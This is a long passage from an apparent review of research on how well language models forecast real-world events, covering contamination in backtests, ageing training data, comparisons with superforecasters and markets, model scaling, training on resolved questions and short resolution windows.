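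*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test for memorisation, applied to forecasts about companies. It treats a contaminated forecast as an honest one plus the term

γ × L × ε,

where ε is the surprise in the outcome, L is how strongly the model has memorised that outcome, and γ is how much the memory affects its forecasts. An honest forecast can't be correlated with the surprise, because nobody could have predicted it. If forecasts do correlate with it, and more so where L is high, the model is probably remembering. The study estimates L from the probability that the model puts on "up" or "down" instead of "unknown". This estimate drops sharply for periods after the training cutoff, as it should if it measures memory.

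### Knowledge that goes out of date

Models also get worse at forecasting as their training data age. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, introduced Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions generated from each day's news. They tested eight models on questions from 2020 to 2024, and average accuracy on the true-or-false questions fell from 64.7% to 50.7% over that period.

Much of the period came before the models' cutoffs, when their training data could include the outcomes, so the drop in accuracy may overstate how quickly they lost forecasting ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 74% in 2023 to 64% in 2024, the year of its cutoff. Two Mistral models also refused to answer increasingly often, and Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. One of these models was right only 36% of the time in 2024, which is much worse than guessing.

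GPT-3.5 gives a cleaner measure of ageing because its cutoff was September 2021, before all of the last three years of questions. It got 59.4% of true-or-false questions right in 2022, 57.1% in 2023 and 56.1% in 2024. On multiple-choice questions it got 44.4%, 41.5% and 43.1%, which is not a clear decline. Ageing therefore seems to have lowered its accuracy by at most a point or two a year, much less than Claude's accuracy fell when questions passed its cutoff. But GPT-3.5 was a weak forecaster to begin with, so its accuracy had less room to fall than a better model's would.

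Recent enough news articles improved the models' accuracy but didn't stop the decline. Most models got slightly worse over time even when Dai and colleagues gave them the article containing the answer. Dai and colleagues think out-of-date training not only leaves a model without recent facts but also makes it harder for the model to understand recent text. The shortcuts in these questions make all the accuracy figures less reliable, but don't obviously explain the decline.

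Live tests prevent leaked outcomes, but a model's knowledge still ages. Suppose two equally skilled models make forecasts in December, one trained on data up to that September and the other on data up to the September before. Neither has seen the outcomes, but the first model's data covers an extra year of elections, laws and wars. It will probably score better, and a chart of accuracy by release date will show this as progress. The improvement is real for somebody choosing which model to use today, but it doesn't show that newer models reason better about the future or that their lead over people will keep growing.

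Comparing each model soon after its release removes most, but perhaps not all, of this advantage. Paleka and colleagues note that cutoffs have moved closer to release dates, so newer models have fresher knowledge at release. Access to search should reduce the advantage more, because a model that can read this week's news depends less on its training data for recent facts. ForecastBench's baseline board, where models have no tools or news, is therefore the most affected by this advantage, and some unknown part of the models' rapid improvement on its market questions could come from fresher knowledge.

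A backtest that gives every model the same questions favors newer models. If the questions are old, the newer models may have seen the answers. If the questions are recent enough that no model has seen the answers, the older models' knowledge is more out of date. A fairer test would give each model questions that opened the same number of months after its own training cutoff, and use market prices to adjust for differences in difficulty.

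### Backtested claims to match top humans

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, announced a forecasting system called 539 in a report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. On 177 past Metaculus questions, the system scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952, where lower is better. Even at face value, this is only a tiny lead over the crowd, and it does not show that the system beats the best forecasters.

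The lead also depended on an adjustment called Platt scaling, which moves forecasts away from 50% to correct for excessive caution. In its simplest form, it replaces a probability p with

pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

so with a = 1.73, a forecast of 70% becomes 81%. Without the adjustment, 539 scored 0.0999 and lost to the crowd, whose forecasts had no such adjustment. The researcher Danny Halawi then tried the system on other questions and could not reproduce the result. Critics also pointed to GPT-4o's uncertain cutoff and to Google's unreliable date filter. The 539 result is now mainly of historical interest, as an example of how little contamination it takes to create a lead of 0.002.

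*AIA Forecaster* describes a much more careful test. Bridgewater's system runs ten forecasts, each with its own searches. A supervising model then looks for disagreements and searches again to resolve them, and Platt scaling adjusts the result. On questions from ForecastBench's July 2024 round, a single forecast scored 0.1182, the average of ten scored 0.1140, and the complete system scored 0.1076. The superforecasters scored 0.1110 (p = 0.15 for the difference from the complete system). The system still scored slightly better when the team also applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts. This answers one of the objections to 539.

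The team used an AI judge to look for leaks and estimated that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. This estimate is probably too low. The judge flagged 236 of 4,411 results, and the team checked a separate sample of 502 by hand. In that sample, 16 of the 81 flagged results contained leaks, as did 9 of the 421 unflagged ones. Flagged results made up 16% of the sample but only 5% of all 4,411, so the sample overstates the share of leaks the judge caught. Applying the two leak rates separately to the flagged and unflagged results gives an estimate of about 3%.

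Both figures are shares of search results, so they can't be compared directly with the 71% that El Lahib and colleagues found, which is a share of questions, each with about 100 pages. If each of Bridgewater's questions drew on ten results and leaks were independent, a 3% leak rate would affect about a quarter of the questions. The true share would be smaller if leaks tend to cluster on the same questions.

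The team removed every flagged response to check how much the leaks mattered, and the score changed only from 0.1159 to 0.1161 (before the supervisor and Platt scaling). In a harsher check, it replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags, and the score rose to 0.1166. These results suggest that the leaks the judge caught had little effect, but they don't measure the effect of any leaks the judge missed. The lead over the superforecasters was only 0.0034, and leaks that fully revealed the outcome on about 3% of the questions would be enough to produce it.

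However, leaked search results can't have improved the model's score by more than 0.009 unless the legitimate results made its forecasts worse. That was the total improvement from search, since the same model scored 0.1230 without it. If its final score were 0.009 worse, the system would be slightly behind the superforecasters, but leaks are very unlikely to account for all of the improvement. The training data might also be contaminated. OpenAI released o3, the model that Bridgewater used, in April 2025, after many of the outcomes were known, although its stated cutoff was earlier than the questions.

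Bridgewater also ran a small live test in August 2025. On the 64 questions that closed within about two weeks, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111, a difference that the team couldn't distinguish from chance. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, much worse than answering 50% every time. Search helped far more than it did on the ForecastBench questions, probably because o3's knowledge was more than a year old by then and recent news had nearly settled many of the questions. This test rules out leaks, but it compares the system with a market instead of superforecasters, and 64 questions are too few to show that the system is better than either.

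The report is therefore decent evidence that a good system was close to the superforecasters by late 2025, but not that it had passed them. Live results at the time were less favorable, with the best outside entries on ForecastBench still 0.017 behind the superforecasters in January 2026. Bridgewater's system may have been better than those entries, or the backtest may have overestimated its accuracy.

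Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, concluded the opposite, that experts were still far ahead. Lu tested 12 models on Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. On the main set of 334 questions, o3 scored 0.1352, while Lu reported a score of 0.0225 for the experts.

However, the experts' figure is the median of their scores on individual questions, while o3's is the mean. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 85% chance and eight of them happen. The forecaster scores 0.0225 on each of those eight and 0.7225 on each of the other two, so the median is 0.0225 but the mean is 0.1625. The median doesn't reflect how bad the mistakes were, and most competent forecasters would get a very low median.

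Lu's tables also give the experts' mean scores.

| | Experts' mean | Best model's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Main set | 0.1573 (157 questions) | 0.1352 (o3, 334 questions) |
| Hold-out set | 0.1222 (41 questions) | 0.1307 (o3-pro, 130 questions) |

On the main set, o3 did better than the experts by 0.022, with a standard error of about 0.021. On the hold-out set, the experts did better than o3-pro by 0.009, with a standard error of about 0.034. The experts answered only some of the questions, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. Lu's study therefore provides no real evidence that the experts were ahead, but it doesn't show that the models were equally accurate. A fair comparison would use the models' and experts' mean scores on the 157 questions that the experts answered.

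### When a backtest can be trusted

A tester can prevent most leaks by following strict rules. The tester must use only questions that were written before their outcomes were known and that could have been settled by the time of the test, whatever the answer. The questions should also come from after the model's release, not just after its stated cutoff. For the model's research, the tester can save web pages in advance and let it search only those. FutureSearch built a benchmark this way, but El Lahib and colleagues point out that it still uses today's Google to rank the saved pages, so the order of the results may reflect later events.

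Careful backtests can give believable results. Lu collected news for the main set after the events, using a date filter, and news for the hold-out set on the day each question opened. If the date filter had let through many useful leaks, the models should have done much better on the main set. But o3 scored 0.1352 on the main set and 0.1375 on the hold-out set, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.1542 and 0.1575. Lu's news service provides short summaries of articles instead of whole web pages, which probably helped limit leaks.

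Backtests are also more trustworthy for some comparisons than for others. Bridgewater's finding that an average of ten forecasts beats a single one doesn't depend much on leaks, because both used the same model, questions and search tools. Comparisons between different models are riskier, as the gpt-oss-120b result showed. So are comparisons between a little searching and a lot, because more searches mean more chances of finding information from after the forecast date.

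The best argument for strict backtests is that they can include so many questions. Detecting a one-point lead in the Metaculus tournaments would take about 26 seasons, while a backtest could cover that many questions in a day. Market prices are an especially useful benchmark because a tester can look up the price on any past date, whereas it is too late to ask superforecasters what they would have predicted then.

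The newest models have the fewest uncontaminated test questions, because the least time has passed since their release. For a model released two months ago, the only safe questions are those that both opened and resolved within the last two months.

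## Comparisons between models of different size, generation and training

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways. To learn which difference improves its forecasts, researchers have to vary one and hold the others fixed as far as they can.

### Size and generation without search

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared six models on Resolved Market Forecasting, a set of 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. About half of the questions resolved by the end of 2024 and the rest from 30 June 2025. The models received only the question, with no news, search or market price. Alibaba's two Qwen2.5 models belong to the same generation and differ mainly in size, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The other four models are two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and two of the more expensive Claude Opus. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes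 of any of the four.

| Forecaster | Stated training cutoff | Brier score, earlier questions (lower is better) | Brier score, later questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
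| Base rate | | 0.233 | 0.216 |

The last row is the score for always forecasting the share of that period's questions that resolved yes.

On the later questions, the larger Qwen model beat the smaller one by 0.024 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.035). If Alibaba trained both on the same amount of text, the larger one used about 4.6 times the compute. The line that Karger and colleagues fitted to ForecastBench's first results predicts a gain of 0.018 from that much extra compute, so the two results are fairly close. However, the smaller model did worse than the base rate, and the larger one did not differ significantly from it. A model can improve that much by making fewer overconfident forecasts, without knowing more about individual events.

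The newer Claude models forecast no better than the older ones. Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Sonnet 4.5 by 0.004 (interval from 0.004 better to 0.011 worse), and Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.1 by 0.009 (0.001 to 0.017 worse). On ForecastBench's baseline board, where models also have no search or prices, the best scores on market questions improved by 0.036 a year. Three months at that rate would bring a gain of 0.009, which the intervals for both upgrades exclude. Opus and Sonnet models of similar age were about equally accurate.

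The evidence that Opus got worse is much weaker than the evidence that it didn't improve. The Opus comparison was one of five, and its interval only just excludes zero. About 60% of the decline comes from 112 questions on geopolitics, politics and finance, which make up 7% of all the questions.

Li, Li and Cong treat all the later questions as falling after the Claude models' cutoffs, but they set the dividing line by the earliest cutoff instead of the latest, and three of the four models have stated cutoffs after it. Sonnet 4.6's training data could have included the outcomes of 480 questions that resolved between Sonnet 4.5's cutoff and its own. This could only have helped the newer model, but it still did no better, so the mistake makes the lack of improvement more convincing.

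Remembered outcomes seem to have made little difference in this test. All six models did better on the later questions, largely because those were easier, as the base-rate scores show. The Qwen models, which the study counts as trained on data from neither period, improved by an average of 0.026, and the Claude models, whose training data covered the earlier period, improved by 0.022. Remembered outcomes probably improved Claude's scores on the earlier questions by a few thousandths at most.

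The study reports a sign of memory in heavily traded markets, which were relatively easy for the Claude models in the earlier period and relatively hard in the later one. But the larger Qwen model shows the same pattern, so something about the questions probably explains part of the pattern.

Topic affected the scores more than the choice of model did. The gap between each model's best and worst topics ranged from 0.067 to 0.125, several times the gain from using the larger Qwen model. Much of this gap is probably because some topics had harder questions. Some topics also had very few questions. Geopolitics was the best topic for Opus 4.1, at 0.102, and the worst for Opus 4.6, at 0.229, on the same 34 questions. The larger effect of topic therefore doesn't show that capability is unimportant.

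The models also made more similar errors on the later questions. The average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.42 on the earlier questions and 0.62 on the later ones, and among the Claude models it rose from 0.53 to 0.75. This is a difference between sets of questions, so it doesn't show that newer models are becoming more alike. Li, Li and Cong think models hedge in the same way when they know little about an event. If two models answer about 30% to everything, their squared errors will be near 0.49 when the answer is yes and near 0.09 when it is no, so their errors will be almost perfectly correlated and averaging their forecasts would hardly improve accuracy.

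### What a test without search can hide

A stronger model may be better mainly at using information, and a test that supplies only the question gives it little to use. Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a bill by Friday. Without news, weak and strong models can both do little more than estimate how often such bills pass. If both are given a report that three members of the governing party have changed sides, the stronger model may infer that the bill has lost its majority.

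*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google and the University of Virginia, gave 16 models the same dated news about each forecasting target, after two AI fact-checkers had removed doubtful items. One task was to predict whether a city's minimum temperature would rise, fall or stay about the same over three days. Given only past temperatures, Claude Opus 5 was right 45.9% of the time and the older Opus 4.6 was right 47.2% of the time. With weather news, Opus 5's accuracy rose to 69.3% and Opus 4.6's to 61.3%. Memory of the actual weather probably doesn't explain Opus 5's larger gain, because it would have helped Opus 5 without the news too. Over seven days, though, Opus 5's lead with news was only about two percentage points.

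When given news, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.6 on seven of the eight main trend tasks, which covered weather, electricity demand and share prices. Tan and colleagues conclude that models that are more capable overall generally forecast better. Size alone made less difference, as the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 beat the 12-billion version on only four of the same eight tasks.

Some of Opus 5's leads are weak evidence of skill. Its largest lead was on medium-sized companies' shares over six months, where it got 59.8% right and Opus 4.6 got 28.6%. These shares rose in about 53% of the long-term outcomes, so a model could have scored almost as well by always predicting a rise.

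LEAF's Polymarket questions about political, business and technology events don't show a clear advantage for Opus 5 over the older Opus 4.6. At the start of a market, Opus 5 had a Brier score of 0.417 and Opus 4.6 had 0.489, where lower is better. With a tenth of the time left, Opus 5 did worse, at 0.288 against 0.233. The intervals are about 0.09 either way, so neither difference is good evidence that one model is more accurate. The scoring is also doubtful, because the prompt asked for the probability of the outcome that actually happened, and a model could do well by giving high probabilities to everything.

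Another test suggests that supplying news doesn't always widen the gap between stronger and weaker models. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several models forecast Polymarket events with and without a fixed set of articles. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the scores above. The articles improved GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 0.725 to 0.623 and that of GLM-4.5-Air, a weaker open model, from 0.801 to 0.702. Both scores fell by about 0.10, so the gap between them hardly changed. If better models have an advantage that appears only in live systems, some of it may therefore come from finding articles rather than reading them.

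### A fitted scaling curve

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) came closest to varying compute alone. Its 85 models shared an architecture and training text, and their training compute ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. In one task, the models received a person's earlier answers to Americans' Changing Lives, a survey that has followed the same people since 1986, and predicted that person's answers in 2019.

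The fitted curve has the form

log(loss) = α + β × log(compute),

where the loss is smaller when a model gives more probability to the actual answer. Compute explained 88% of the variation in loss. The researchers then tested 35 larger open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, from seven families. A single measure of general capability, calculated from many benchmarks, explained 60% of the variation (r² = 0.60). This is good evidence that predictions of this kind improve with general scale, even though developers don't train models for them.

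The improvement is slow, however. The best of the larger models, Yi 1.5 34B, had a loss of 0.9 and got 65% of the answers right. Raising its accuracy by five percentage points would require the loss to fall by 0.36, which would take over 1,000 times more compute according to the fit. At that rate, ten times the compute removes at most about 16% of the loss.

A large developer could afford to use a thousand times more compute than Yi did, but a gain of five points would be small for the expense. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Yi has 34 billion parameters and trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7 × 10²³ operations. A thousand times that is 7 × 10²⁶, not far above the estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3 in early 2025.

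Ziems and colleagues also estimate that accuracy can't rise above about 77% if the trends continue. They seem to have extended the straight line between loss and accuracy to zero loss, since 65 + 0.9 × (5 ÷ 0.36) is about 77. But a model with zero loss would give every correct answer a probability of 100%, so its accuracy would be 100%. The relationship therefore can't stay linear all the way to zero loss, and 77% isn't a real limit on accuracy.

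The study covers models without search and before the additional training that turns them into assistants or reasoning models. Its compute curve stops at 10²⁰ operations, and the largest recent models used millions of times more. The curve's slope may be a poor guide to the accuracy of systems that research an election or a central bank's decision before forecasting it.

### Training on resolved questions

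Developers can also train a model to forecast. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several forecasts for a question whose outcome the trainer knows, and training makes the reasoning behind the better-scoring forecasts more likely. Outcomes are partly luck, so it takes many questions for the luck to average out. For example, when a die comes up six, a model that correctly gave that result a one-in-six chance scores worse than a model that was overconfident it would happen.

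The smallest model to do well had 1.5 billion parameters. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained and scored it against Polymarket prices instead of outcomes. It scored −0.415 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62, where closer to zero is better. The result shows that a tiny model can learn to estimate a price from a news summary, but it can't show that the model is more accurate than the price, because copying the price would get the best possible score.

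Some of the events had also effectively been decided already. For example, one summary written in October 2025 concerned a ceasefire deadline that had passed in July. When Levy trained models on real outcomes instead, the models ended up answering 50% to every question.

After the price training, models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters reached similar scores. This is weak evidence against a benefit from size, because each size had only two runs and the largest model's two runs differed a lot. Levy also found that Claude gained more than the small models from longer summaries, so a larger model may have an advantage that appears only with longer inputs.

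In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) successfully trained a model on real outcomes by using far more questions. They had AI models write about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them. On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, the resulting model, OpenForecaster, had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which has about 15 times as many parameters. However, some larger models named the correct answer more often, and a few beat it on Metaculus questions.

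In a separate experiment with a Llama model, accuracy kept improving as the training set grew, provided the questions were well filtered. Over 40% of the questions that the AI models first selected contained the answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 from which only the leaked answers had been removed.

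The company Lightning Rod Labs reports similar results for its own models. Its paper *Foresight-32B* describes a live test on 251 Polymarket questions from July and August 2025, in which a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.199 and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.205 (lower is better). If the two models' errors differed as much as those of the two Opus models in the Polymarket comparison, the interval around this 0.006 difference would extend about 0.02 either way with 251 questions.

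Outside benchmarks provide better evidence. Lightning Rod Labs (2026) reported that a later model, Foresight-v3, which runs on a single graphics processor, had reached fourth place on ForecastBench's tournament board in July. Its Brier Index, on which higher is better, was 67.7, against 69.3 for the superforecasters. That board allows any method and shows entrants the market price, so the score doesn't measure the effect of training alone. Prophet Arena, a live benchmark run by University of Chicago researchers, gives every model the same information. According to Lightning Rod Labs' *How we built the number 1 AI forecaster*, Foresight-v3 reached first place there, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. This is fairly good evidence that training on outcomes can make up for a model's much smaller size.

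Mantic has tried the same approach with gpt-oss-120b. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, it did so because the most successful tournament systems had until then combined off-the-shelf models with specialised research tools. In Mantic's test of model combinations, the best mix included this trained model but was only slightly less accurate without it.

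### What the training improves

In the AlphaBet experiment, Ye and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Amazon trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast 1,028 Polymarket events at several dates before each one resolved. On 230 events from March to May 2026, training lowered the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better), about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624.

To separate research from judgment, one experiment had the original and trained versions of a model each forecast from two saved sets of articles, one that the model had found before training and one that it had found after. With the old articles, the original version scored 0.702 and the trained version 0.642 (lower is better). The new articles improved the trained version's score by a further 0.014. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately, and the rest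 from finding better evidence. Part of the improvement in judgment didn't depend on evidence, since the trained version also scored 0.035 better when it saw only the question.

Training on forecasts from several dates for each event also helped. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668. The advantage of using several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, but 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

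The details of the training method also matter. Ye and colleagues also applied the OpenForecaster method to GLM-4.5-Air, and the model's score on the Polymarket events worsened from 0.731 to 0.765, though it improved on another benchmark. The method trains a model on preselected articles, and the resulting model searched less than the original. A rival team ran this comparison, so it isn't a neutral test, but it suggests that the method's benefits don't always extend to a system that has to do its own research.

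A standard training step can also make forecasts overconfident. Training usually compares the scores of several forecasts for the same question, then divides the differences by the spread of the scores. For example, a model might forecast 5% on one try and 15% on another for an event with a true chance of 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the 5% forecast has the better ordinary Brier score by 0.02. If it does happen, the 15% forecast is better by 0.18. The event fails to happen nine times as often as it happens, so the small downward adjustments balance the large upward ones and the forecasts stay around 10%. Dividing by the spread makes all the adjustments the same size, so the forecasts drift towards zero. When Ye and colleagues left out the division, the model's probabilities improved, although it picked the right outcome about as often as before.

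Even after training, the model was well behind the market. The market's logarithmic score was better by 0.40 on average, which means the market typically gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times as much probability as the model did. Sonnet 4.6 trailed the market by almost the same amount.

### More research and reasoning per question

A developer can also have the same model reason more about each question. Ye and colleagues found that raising Sonnet 4.6's reasoning setting from low to high improved its score from 0.656 to 0.624 (lower is better). That improvement was as large as the difference between some of the models in their test. The intervals for the two scores overlap, but Sonnet 4.6 also did better at the high setting on their other benchmark, and all eight models in Metaculus's spring tournament did better at the higher setting.

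FutureSearch's *Forecasting accuracy scales with research* describes a test of how accuracy changes with the amount of research available. The company collected 52,000 findings from the written reasoning behind 4,517 AI forecasts on 1,515 past questions. Each finding is a dated fact, for example that the IMF's calendar listed no meeting on Lebanon before July. After an agent made a forecast, it received the findings most relevant to the question and could revise its answer. These findings were all dated before the forecast, and none came from the agent's own research.

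As the library grew, GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement in Brier score rose from 0.0004 to 0.0166. Opus 5, which started as the better forecaster, gained only 0.0022 from the full library. Neither model's gains had levelled off, which FutureSearch interprets as a preliminary scaling law. The company attributes the trend to the difficulty of finding useful facts. If each search has a 5% chance of finding a particular fact, it takes 14 searches to have an even chance of finding it.

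Earlier research on the same questions may explain part of the curve. The full library has about 34 findings for every test question, from about three earlier forecasts per question. A larger library therefore contains more of what other agents had already discovered about the question being asked. The gains could level off once the library covers all the test questions, even if FutureSearch keeps adding findings about other matters. The company could check this by excluding findings from research on the same question.

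FutureSearch also argues that research, not reasoning, limits the best agents. On 32 questions, Opus 5 alone found 23.7% of the decisive facts, while GPT-5.6 Sol alone found 7.5%. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells forecasting research, but the difference is well outside the uncertainty intervals. The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with AlphaBet, where better judgment produced most of the gain. GLM-4.5-Air was much worse than GPT-5.6 Terra at forecasting from the same articles, so it had more room to improve in judgment than a frontier model would.

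The evidence that size improves accuracy is strongest among small models, and training on outcomes can largely substitute for size. For frontier models, the evidence favors more research and reasoning per question, while how much a new generation helps seems to depend on whether the model has useful information. Several of these methods help weaker models more. Training brought GLM-4.5-Air level with Sonnet 4.6, and the library helped GPT-5.6 Sol over seven times as much as Opus 5. As such methods spread, average accuracy could rise quickly while the best model's lead shrinks.

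## Short resolution windows and what they leave untested

Most of the evidence comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months of the forecast. Many important decisions depend on what will happen over several years, or on what would happen if somebody took a particular action. AI forecasters have very little track record on either kind of question.

### How short the tests are

ForecastBench publishes its first rankings after about ten days and its main ones after 50 days, while the Metaculus Cup lasts about four months. ForecastBench's dataset questions look further ahead. The organisers' slides, ForecastBench (2025), list eight dates for a standard dataset question: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days after the forecast, and one, three, five and ten years after it. But nobody can score a three-year forecast from the July 2024 round until July 2027, or a ten-year forecast until 2034. The models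 that made those forecasts are already out of date. Comparing four generations of models, released a year apart, on three-year forecasts would take at least six years.

Short resolution windows also affect the claim of parity with superforecasters. Cassi's leading entry is dated 10 May 2026 and, according to Dominus, first passed the superforecasters on market questions 50 days later, on 29 June. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July, only the entry's 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts could have resolved, whereas the superforecasters' forecasts had been resolving for two years. The superforecasters answered about 110 dataset questions and had 521 resolved items by August, nearly five dates per question, so their score must include many forecasts made a year ahead.

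The difficulty adjustment accounts for distant dates being harder for everyone to forecast, but it can't show whether Cassi's system would match the superforecasters a year ahead. The leaderboard combines all the dates into one dataset score. Since the institute publishes the forecasts, researchers could calculate a separate score for each date and see whether the 2024 models performed worse relative to the superforecasters on more distant dates.

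### Which questions resolve quickly

Tests with short resolution windows favor questions whose answers are published soon and often, such as share prices, inflation rates and counts of protests. These questions usually have long records that a model can use to work out base rates. Good Judgment noted in April 2026 that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved, and that these were disproportionately dataset questions with short horizons. It contrasted them with its clients' questions, where data are often scarce and conditions change quickly.

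Half of ForecastBench's market questions are also nearly settled when forecasters see them, with prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves strong forecasters little room to stand out. Among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market, Dominus found that results relative to the price differed by 0.013 between the most uncertain and the most settled questions. That difference is large compared with the superforecasters' lead over the market, which is only 0.017.

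Prices also become much more accurate as a market ages. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) scored the latest price in 120 markets at three stages. The Brier score (lower is better) was 0.203 a fifth of the way through a market's life, 0.170 at the halfway point and 0.114 in the last 24 hours.

Scoring questions as soon as they resolve creates another bias, because an event with a distant deadline can happen early but usually can't be ruled out early. Suppose 1,000 events each have a 20% chance of happening within two years. After 50 days, about 14 of them will have happened, and a tester can score only those. On these events, an accurate forecast of 20% has a squared error of 0.64, while an overconfident forecast of 90% has an error of only 0.01. Subtracting the market's error doesn't fix this, because an accurate market price would also be 20% and have the same large error. Dataset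 questions avoid the problem because they resolve on fixed dates.

### How the edge might change with distance

Tests on questions that resolve soon could overstate AI's long-range forecasting ability. An AI system can read this week's news about hundreds of questions, but that news matters much less for an event five years away. Such tests could also understate AI's ability, because almost everybody knows the answer just before an event resolves, which leaves a better forecaster little room to improve on the rest. Both could be true at different time horizons. Far enough ahead, nobody can do much better than base rates, so any lead AI has should be small for very near and very distant events and largest somewhere in between, but nobody knows where it would peak.

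*TimeSeek* comes closest to measuring this. It tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, without showing them the price. The skill score is

1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score),

so 0 means that the model was as accurate as the market, and −1 means that it had twice the market's error.

| Point in the market's life | Claude Opus 4.5 | Average of ten models | Average gain from search |
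|---|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | +0.17 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| 25% | +0.06 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 50% | −0.14 | −0.49 | +0.23 |
| 75% | −0.17 | −0.67 | +0.34 |
| Just before closing | −0.83 | −1.11 | +1.18 |

The models did best against the market when the event was furthest away. On average, they were as accurate as the market price just after a market opened, but their error was about twice the market's by the end. Search hardly helped at the beginning but helped a great deal at the end, though traders evidently used the late news even better. This supports the idea that fast research matters most shortly before the event.

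The skill score exaggerates the decline, because the same shortfall looks larger when the market's own error is small. If these prices were about as accurate as those in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Claude's lead at the opening would be about 0.03 and its deficit before closing about 0.09, which is still a big change. A more serious problem is that hindsight could have helped the early forecasts. The test used only markets that resolved after the models' latest stated training cutoff, in October 2025, but some of those markets had opened months earlier, so a model could know about events that traders at the opening did not. GPT-5.2 beat the opening price even without search, which could reflect skill or hindsight. The paper also gives no confidence intervals.

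Live forecasts avoid the hindsight problem and show a similar pattern. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Prophet Arena, found that several leading models were more accurate than the market well before resolution, while the market was the most accurate close to resolution. However, 76% of the 1,367 events were in sports, where trading can continue during a match. The organisers also showed the models the current market price, so their early lead reflects the models and the market combined.

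Neither study measures long-range forecasting in the usual sense. Half of the *TimeSeek* markets lasted 89 days or less, and all lasted less than a year. The results mainly show that market forecasts improve faster than model forecasts as news arrives, and that a new market with few traders is not a very demanding benchmark.

Which model forecasts best can also depend on how far ahead it has to predict. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) compared two models trained for the task, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, against the general-purpose GLM-5.3. On short horizons, the larger trained model scored 56.4 and GLM-5.3 scored 48.9, where higher is better. On long horizons, GLM-5.3 led by 57.4 to 52.3. The smaller trained model also did worse at long range. Task-specific training might therefore improve a model's ranking in short-horizon tests without making it the best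 choice for long-horizon questions. This doesn't seem inevitable, since training with several dates for each event in the AlphaBet experiment helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

### What people can do at long range

Human forecasters have shown skill at predicting events most of a year ahead. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well at 300 days as regular forecasters did at 60. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a version of this finding in which the regular forecasters were looking 100 days ahead. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) reports that superforecasters had a lower average error on any day up to 300 days ahead than users of the company's public site had at 30 days.

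These versions use different measures and comparison groups, and the last comes from a company advertising its own forecasters. But they all suggest that superforecasters have a large advantage over ordinary forecasters at time horizons where AI's parity with superforecasters is mostly untested. Some of that advantage may come from teamwork. The 2015 paper *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes picking the top performers each year and putting them into elite teams.

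Records of forecasts with horizons longer than one year are much rarer. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record their predictions. The last column gives the Brier score the forecasters would have had if their probabilities had been perfectly calibrated.

| Time to resolution | Forecasts | Brier score (lower is better) | Expected score if calibrated |
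|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

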